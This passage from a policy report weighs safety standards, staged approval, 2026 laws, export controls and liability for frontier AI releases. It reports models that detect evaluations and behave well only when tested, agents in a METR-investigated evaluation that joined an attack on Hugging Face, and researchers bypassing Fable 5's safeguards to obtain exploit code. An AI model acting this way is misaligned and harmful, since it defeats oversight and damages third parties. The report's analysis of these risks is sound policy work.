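Unlike a waiting period, a safety standard accounts for how ready each system is. Suppose Alder needs 20 days to fix the faults in its model and Birch needs 70. Under a 45-day waiting period, Alder has to wait 25 days after its model is ready, and Birch can release 25 days before its model is ready. Under a standard that measured readiness perfectly, each would release on the day it finished fixing its model.

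Firms would still want to be first, but they would get there by fixing faults faster. This is why a standard at the right level did best in Qi's model, where the regulator can observe quality directly. Real regulators have to rely on tests and documents, so firms may compete to pass the tests without making the system safer.

### Passing unsafe systems and holding back safe ones

A standard can let an unsafe system through or hold back a safe one. The first error depends on b, the share of unsafe systems that the standard's test detects, and the second depends on a, the share of safe systems that fail it. The table compares two hypothetical standards applied to 100 systems, of which 20 are unsafe.

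| | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of unsafe systems detected (b) | 70% | 95% |
| Share of safe systems wrongly failed (a) | 5% | 30% |
| Unsafe systems released | 6 | 1 |
| Safe systems held back | 4 | 24 |
| Chance that a released system is unsafe | 7% | 2% |

The strict standard prevents five harmful releases and holds back 20 more safe systems. If each mistake delays a safe system by one period, society loses the firm's profit and the users' benefit for that period, or 1 + C. The strict standard is then better if

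p(b₂ − b₁)D > (1 − p)(a₂ − a₁)(1 + C),

where 1 marks the lenient standard and 2 the strict one. With these figures, the total harm D from an unsafe system must be more than four times 1 + C. If profit and users' benefit are $100 million each, the strict standard is worthwhile only when an unsafe system would do more than $800 million of harm. A sensible standard therefore varies with the worst thing a system could do.

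The number of times a developer may retake the test also matters. An unsafe system that has a 5 percent chance of passing the strict test has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A regulator that sees only the successful attempt will be far too confident that the system is safe.

### Standards for the model, the developer and the argument

A standard for the model sets a test result that the system must achieve, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests it may answer. Such a rule is easy to state and applies to the system people will use, but it is only as reliable as the test.

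A standard for the developer covers how the company works, and might require a safety plan, protection against theft of the model's weights, or an official with the power to stop a release. The White House accord of September 2026 takes this approach. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that companies promise to set up internal controls, appoint a team to run them, hire an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this because companies can still choose their own methods and auditor.

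An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan without judging whether the plan is any good. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's law has this weakness because a company could comply while announcing that it does almost nothing about the risks. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further by having licensed outside organisations assess whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate, which would require someone to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

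A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted even without those controls. As models become more capable, the argument from incapability stops working and developers have to rely on the others.

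Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model cannot help with a serious attack, but there is a 20 percent chance that the tests are wrong. The developer also has a filter for harmful requests, with a 10 percent chance of failure. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 2 percent. But if the people who built the filter overlooked the same thing as the testers, the filter might fail in half of the cases where the tests were wrong, making the chance of both failures 10 percent. A reviewer who checks each claim separately could miss this higher risk.

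Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. But the method failed with a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date would have an even stronger motive to assume its system is safe.

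A regulator can control a release date more closely by requiring a test result or safety case for each new model than by requiring a yearly audit of the developer. The audit might take place ten months before a release or two months after it.

### Can tests measure readiness?

Even a model that passes every test may fail occasionally in use. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI claims, could then fail 3.6 million times a week if each person used it once. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That much testing makes sense only for failures that would do serious damage.

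The calculation also assumes that the test is hard enough to tell systems apart, but this is no longer always true. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could estimate only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours".

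A test at its ceiling still has some use. A rule that demanded extra safeguards for any model that scored above eight hours would have covered Mythos Preview. A 40-hour limit, however, would be impossible to apply, because a 20-hour model and a 100-hour model might get similar scores. Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to prepare, because someone has to work for two and a half weeks to measure how long a 100-hour task takes a person.

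Testers also need the model to behave as it would in ordinary use, and it may not if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. These models are now old, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that the ability to tell tests from real use had become more common.

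A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, so recognition alone does not invalidate a result. But suppose a test detects 80 percent of unsafe systems when they behave normally, and 25 percent of unsafe systems behave well whenever they are tested. The test then detects only 60 percent of unsafe systems. If more than 37.5 percent behave well whenever they are tested, the detection rate falls below 50 percent, the level at which waiting for the test stopped being worthwhile in the one-firm model with equal periods.

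Testing can also cause harm. METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

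Choi and colleagues' model leaves out accidents of this kind. In the one-firm example with a 20 percent chance of a fault, waiting for the good test was worth $16 million more than immediate release. If the firm expected accidents during testing to cost it more than that, it would do better to release at once. Since early release would expose the public to the same faults, the better remedy is to set a standard for the testing site as well as the AI model.

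### Who would do the testing?

Independent testing could become a bottleneck. Suppose four developers each release a model every two months, for a total of 24 a year. If each model needs separate examinations for biological, hacking and loss-of-control risks, and each examination takes a team three weeks, the year's work comes to 216 team-weeks. If each team works 45 weeks a year, the country would need five teams. Four teams could examine only 20 of the 24 models. The other four would have to wait, however safe they were, or be released untested.

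*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. Public bodies compete with developers for the same experts. One of the report's contributors and advisers has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the state's AI law, and two others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

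The federal government has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. But its priorities can change with the administration. The Trump administration created it by restructuring the former AI Safety Institute, as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security (Liu 2026).

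Private auditors could add capacity, but they have a motive to please whoever pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI system.

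ARI proposes a similar arrangement in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The government would examine developers itself, accredit private verifiers and eventually assign one to each area of risk. Anthropic prefers to leave more to the market. Its draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator might still be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again.

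### What the law demands before release

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

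The Act does not require approval before release, but the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and, under Article 93, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that expects to be asked to withdraw a model may delay its release.

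A voluntary code of practice shows how providers can comply. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, but if they search and fail to find qualified ones, the code lets them release the model without independent evaluation.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that much depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. If regulators do not hear about such incidents, they cannot use them to judge whether the next model is ready.

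California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing those risks and to report certain incidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law left out several requirements of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these included yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

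SB 53 can still affect a release date through the developer's own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework rules out release before a certain test, releasing without the test is illegal. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, and it gives developers a reason to promise less.

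New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and appear to have removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. These audits could expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but developers don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

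*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls this the right starting point because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. California may go further, as it published recommendations on 18 November for more legislation, including safety and security standards and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

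The Senate draft of September 2026 would have given the federal government a direct say over release dates. It would have placed a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, legally obliging them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked them to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Stan adds that a company could have challenged a blocked release in federal court.

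The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether a model would stay off the market during the court case. This might matter more to a developer than the verdict, because technical leads are so short that a company would probably lose its lead even if it won the case after three months. Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

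The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a narrower power to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would make the government ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, and would limit the grounds to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

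| Measure | Main demand | Could it move a release date? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework | Only through the developer's own promises | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Apparently not by itself | Takes effect in January 2027 |
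| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework and yearly audits | Not directly | Passed, audits from 2028 |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | Yes, the government could block a release | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessment by licensed verifiers | Yes, in an emergency | Not law, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluation | Yes, by order of a judge | Not law |

Most powers to stop a release are emergency powers, which require the government to show that a model is dangerous. A true readiness standard would require the developer to show that the model is safe, so inconclusive tests would hold back a release that would go ahead under an emergency power.

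The US government used export controls, rather than either kind of rule, to make Anthropic suspend access to two models in June 2026. The suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that any attempt to restrict a model needs clear safeguards, including compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. With a written standard, the developer would also know in advance what it had to fix.

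### Which event should trigger the standard?

A rule that applies at public release does not cover internal deployment. If Alder finishes a model in March and releases it in September, its staff may use the model for six months before the standard applies. During that time, the model could break out of a test environment, thieves could steal its weights, or Alder could use it to build a more dangerous successor.

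A strict release standard could even lengthen the internal stage. A company that cannot yet sell its model can still use it for research and gain from the feedback loop that Choi and colleagues describe. The standard would protect customers better, but the risks inside the company would last longer and outsiders would know less about them.

Some measures already apply before deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This only requires disclosure, but it lets officials learn of a danger before release. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and its emergency orders could suspend internal use. ARI wants developers to report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research.

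An earlier trigger is harder to define. Training computation is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But computation is a poor measure of danger once methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today will fall below the threshold in about 19 months. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models.

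Testing capability during development would track the danger more closely, but these tests have the weaknesses already described. A regulator could use the amount of computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards must be in place before staff use a model.

Some critics would rather regulate what people do with AI. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules on domestic uses broadly feasible but thinks the global nature of frontier development weakens the usual tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models. Rules on uses also come too late to prevent harm inside the developer's laboratory. But a use-based standard is a better fit for medical advice or hiring, because a hospital or an employer may know more than the developer about the likely damage.

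### Do standards favour large firms or freeze current methods?

Safety rules have fixed costs, which burden small companies most. If a rule requires $5 million a year in audits and paperwork, it costs a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05 percent of its revenue and a company with $20 million in sales 25 percent. Large developers may welcome such a rule. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues for federal legislation, and Anthropic drafted a bill that would regulate the company itself.

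The usual response is to exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and few companies without large funds can train a frontier model anyway. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. A regulator could instead apply the same standard to both and pay for the small company's tests.

Industry groups object more to differing rules than to a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued in December that inconsistent state laws could be especially costly for smaller businesses, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His examples included age checks on websites, which affect far more small companies than frontier safety rules do.

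The fear that standards will freeze current methods has better support. Early US nuclear regulation helped lock in one reactor design, and AI tests go out of date much faster than reactors. If a law named METR's current tasks, regulators would already have trouble using them to rank the best models. *Radical Optionality* adds that a precautionary approach gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. The essay recommends that governments build their ability to regulate before deciding on the rules.

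Legislators can reduce the danger by writing the goal into the law and leaving the tests to a body that can update them. Under ARI's proposal, verifiers would share what they learn to inform the next round of standards. Safety cases are more flexible still, because a developer can argue for a better method. But they require more judgment from the reviewer and make the outcome harder to predict.

A weak federal standard could also override stricter state rules and prevent the law from adapting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on certain state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. On 19 November Representative Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that are more protective. States could then correct a federal standard that proved too lenient, though companies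 would have to follow several sets of rules.

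## Would approval in stages work when regulator and developer disagree about the risk?

A regulator and a developer can look at the same test results and still disagree about how dangerous a system is. Staged approval is meant to settle the disagreement with a limited trial before general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, that staged approval works better than taxing harm when developers are more optimistic than society.

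### How large should the trial be?

The model has one developer, no rivals and two periods. The developer chooses how many people get the system in the first period. If more people use it, everyone is more likely to learn how harmful it is, but a harmful system also does more damage. The developer can withdraw the system before the second period. The developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, so they get no net benefit (C = 0).

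The paper gives general formulas without estimates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a full release earns Alder $100 million per period, and an unsafe system does $500 million of harm to other people per period. The regulator thinks the system is 40 percent likely to be unsafe, while Alder thinks 10 percent. The two periods count equally. A trial on a share s of the population earns that share of the profit, does that share of any harm, and has a √s chance of revealing whether the system is safe.

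By the regulator's estimate, a full release in the first period would earn $100 million and do $200 million of expected harm. A trial is therefore a loss while it lasts. It pays off only if it shows that the system is safe, which then earns $100 million in the second period. In units of $100 million, the trial is worth

δ(1 − p)√s − (pD − 1)s,

which is 0.6√s − s with these figures. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

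| Share of the population in the trial | Chance of learning the truth | Expected loss in period one | Expected gain in period two | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 9% | 30% | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 60 | −40 |

The best trial covers 9 percent of the population. Without regulation, Alder would skip the trial because it pays for none of the harm. It would release the system to everyone and keep it on the market even if it was unsafe. Society's expected loss would be $200 million.

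### Why a harm tax leaves the disagreement in place

Suppose the government charges Alder for the harm that actually occurs. If Alder agreed with the regulator about the risk, it would expect a bill of $200 million for a full release and would choose the 9 percent trial without being required to. But Alder thinks the risk is only 10 percent, so it expects a bill of $50 million against revenue of $100 million. It releases to everyone immediately, and the expected loss to society is $40 million.

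The same optimism distorts the decision about general release. Suppose Alder ran the 9 percent trial and learned nothing from it, which happens 70 percent of the time. Alder would still expect to gain $50 million from a full release in the second period, while the regulator would expect society to lose $100 million.

The government could instead set the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. The tax on a full release would be $200 million while nobody knows whether the system is safe, $500 million if a trial has shown that it is unsafe, and nothing if a trial has shown that it is safe. Alder would then make the right decision about general release, whatever it believes. But it would still run too large a trial, testing on 20 percent of the population. It thinks a trial is 90 percent likely to show that the system is safe, while the regulator thinks 60 percent, so Alder values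 the information more than the regulator does.

An extra charge could correct this, but its size would depend on how optimistic Alder is. If the regulator asked, Alder would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. One tax rate for every developer does not solve the problem either. Raising the rate on trials from $200 million to $250 million per full release would bring Alder's trial down to 9 percent, but a developer that agreed with the regulator would then test on only 4 percent, which is too few.

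| Policy | What Alder does in period one | Expected value to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---:|
| No regulation | Releases to everyone | −200 |
| Tax on actual harm | Releases to everyone | −40 |
| Tax set in advance | Tests on 20% | 7 |
| Staged approval | Tests on 9% | 9 |

In this example, a tax set in advance achieves three quarters of the best result, so the case against it is much weaker than the case against taxing actual harm. (Qi's harm tax did worse, but the remaining problem there was rivalry.) The tax set in advance does much worse if the law caps it at the developer's revenue, because the trial then costs Alder nothing and Alder runs it on the whole population.

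### How the two-stage rule works

Under the rule Guerreiro and colleagues propose, the regulator first compares the expected harm with the benefit. If the benefit is larger, which in the example means a risk below 20 percent, the developer may release to everyone. Otherwise, the regulator limits the trial to the best size. After the trial, it approves general release if the expected benefit now exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the system.

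The regulator never has to find out what Alder believes. Alder is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so it wants a trial at least as large as the limit and will always test up to that limit. The result depends on the regulator choosing the size of the trial, which it could also do with a tax that took all of Alder's revenue unless Alder tested on exactly 9 percent.

However, a limit cannot make a cautious developer test on more people. This problem does not arise in the model because no developer in it is more pessimistic than society. If Alder and Birch were each holding back so that the other would take the first risk, staged approval would leave them both waiting.

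The rule is also harsh when a trial is uninformative. In the example, 70 percent of trials teach the regulator nothing, and it then withdraws the system even though it still thinks the system is 60 percent likely to be safe. A real regulator would probably order another trial, but the model ends after two periods.

An earlier version, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), also let the developer choose how novel a system to build. In that version, testing and approval did not guarantee the best outcome, because developers could still choose the wrong degree of novelty. The 2026 version takes the system as given, so its stronger result applies only after the developer has decided what to build.

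The 2026 paper also considers harm to users, such as weaker memory from relying on a chatbot. Users who notice this harm pay less for the system, which makes release less profitable. If they overlook it, the developer can charge the full price, and its choice moves further from what is best for society. The two-stage rule still works as long as the regulator counts the harm that users miss.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

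The paper measures welfare using society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If Alder's estimate of 10 percent was right, immediate release would have been worth $140 million over the two periods, and the two-stage rule only about $32 million. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxing actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two do not disagree much, and the government can enforce payment.

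Even a large trial may also fail to reveal the danger. If one person in a million would use a system for a serious attack, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. Developers usually choose trusted partners, which lowers the chance further. The model allows harm to differ between the trial and later use only at random, but a harm that builds up slowly would consistently make systems look safer in trials than they are.

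If one user can cause a disaster, a small trial does not limit the damage. Suppose an unsafe system would do its full $500 million of harm however few people had it. The 9 percent trial would then lose $191 million in expectation, compared with a later gain of $18 million. No trial of any size would be worthwhile, so the developer would have to learn what it could in the laboratory.

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by leaving the second period out of the calculation, so the regulator should approve a system immediately if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. This leaves out the useful option of holding a trial on the developer's own servers and publishing the weights later. Such a trial still would not show what people do after they remove the model's safeguards.

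Competition can affect when developers start their trials. Birch may wait to learn from Alder's trial, or Alder may hurry to start one because its trial customers are likely to stay. A regulator could reduce the advantage of starting first by choosing the participants itself or by running both trials at the same time.

### Financial sandboxes and self-driving cars

In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox", where firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have since copied it, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. The authority reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms in its first group went on towards a wider launch after testing. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues later found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox.

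These results show that the sandbox helped firms, but they don't measure how many harmful products it stopped. The firms also had a strong reason to take part, because UK law requires authorisation for many financial services and the sandbox made authorisation easier to get. A frontier developer that can already release its model has much less to gain from a sandbox. Guerreiro and colleagues think their rule resembles the EU's AI Act. The Act provides for sandboxes, but developers choose whether to apply to one.

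Regulation of self-driving cars comes closer to compulsory staged approval. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) describe pilot programmes that confine the cars to particular areas and conditions. In California, a company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the cars to the public.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, had passed all these stages by August 2023, when the state allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

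The state was able to reverse its approval within weeks, and Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits. But the earlier stages had not shown how the car would behave with a person underneath it. Trials must be very large to detect rare harms. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

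The Cruise case also shows what can happen when the developer controls the evidence. The department accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at first, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. In the model, by contrast, the regulator and the developer always see the same trial results.

### Limited AI releases in 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict its own release to learn about risks. They now cite Project Glasswing, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, as an example. The limits were also a precaution, since Anthropic had warned that the model's ability to find security vulnerabilities made it too risky to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026). The partners used the time to repair their software. Their experience shows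 how defenders use such a model, but little about how criminals would.

Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026) reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a regulator can only vary the number of users. Anthropic also varied what each group could do, so most people got the AI model's ordinary abilities while its hacking abilities stayed in a limited release.

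OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking functions, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

In another limited release, on 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the US government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had postponed the full launch at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A regulator that chooses which companies take part in a trial also gives them a head start on their competitors.

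### How export law held up Anthropic's models

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

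Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain it. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, relaying Reuters, reports that the letter named China and Russia.

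Both the target and the breadth of the order were new. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's servers was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that is-informed letters usually concern specific trading partners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

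The government and Anthropic disagreed about the risk, much as the regulator and developer do in the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from foreign governments.

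Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. In June, members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its finding and whether it had followed the law's procedure for naming an emerging technology, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said that the law did not require them to.

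The suspension ended in steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to his letter. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's commitments in return, which included working with the government on the release of future models and reporting malicious activity.

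Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Lutnick described the process as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though no US law required approval before release.

The order of events was almost the reverse of the two-stage rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, withdrew it, and released it again after the government had studied it. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on servers the company controlled, but customers lost access for 19 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically keeps its lead.

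The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale like this would let a regulator and a developer agree before a trial starts on which results should lead to withdrawal, even if they still disagreed about the overall risk.

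Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to use if they stay out of the voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. The threat may persuade more developers to take part, but they can't tell from it what they must show about a model to keep it on the market.

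## Can liability and insurance make firms wait?

Under liability law, a developer chooses when to release a system and pays afterwards if it does harm. Nobody has to judge the system before release, and the choice of date draws on the developer's knowledge of its own system, which is usually greater than a regulator's. But like a tax on actual harm, liability does little to restrain an overconfident developer.

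### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm its system causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?* with rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. US law already applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil wants to treat frontier AI in much the same way.

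The two rules affect the release date differently. Suppose Alder has no rival and earns $100 million per period from a safe system, while users gain another $200 million. An unsafe system does $600 million of harm, of which Alder must pay $200 million if it is liable. A one-period test detects 80 percent of unsafe systems, and the courts regard that test as reasonable care. The table gives expected values in millions of dollars, with the two periods weighted equally.

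| Chance that the system is unsafe | Alder releases now | Alder tests first, negligence | Alder tests first, strict liability | Value to society of testing first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | −20 | 45 | 23 | 69 |
| 80% | −120 | 20 | −12 | −36 |

At a risk of 55 percent, Alder tests first under both strict liability and negligence. It has a stronger reason to test under negligence, because a developer that has tested owes nothing for the faults the test missed. At 80 percent, society would be better off if Alder dropped the system. Alder does drop it under strict liability, but under negligence it runs the test, releases the system if it passes, and leaves other people to bear the remaining risk.

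A careful firm pays no damages under a negligence rule, so the rule doesn't discourage it from taking up an activity that is too dangerous even when done carefully (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Negligence also depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If they judged care by the industry's usual practice, and competition had already shortened everyone's tests to a few days, a developer that tested for a few days would look careful.

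### How much should a developer pay?

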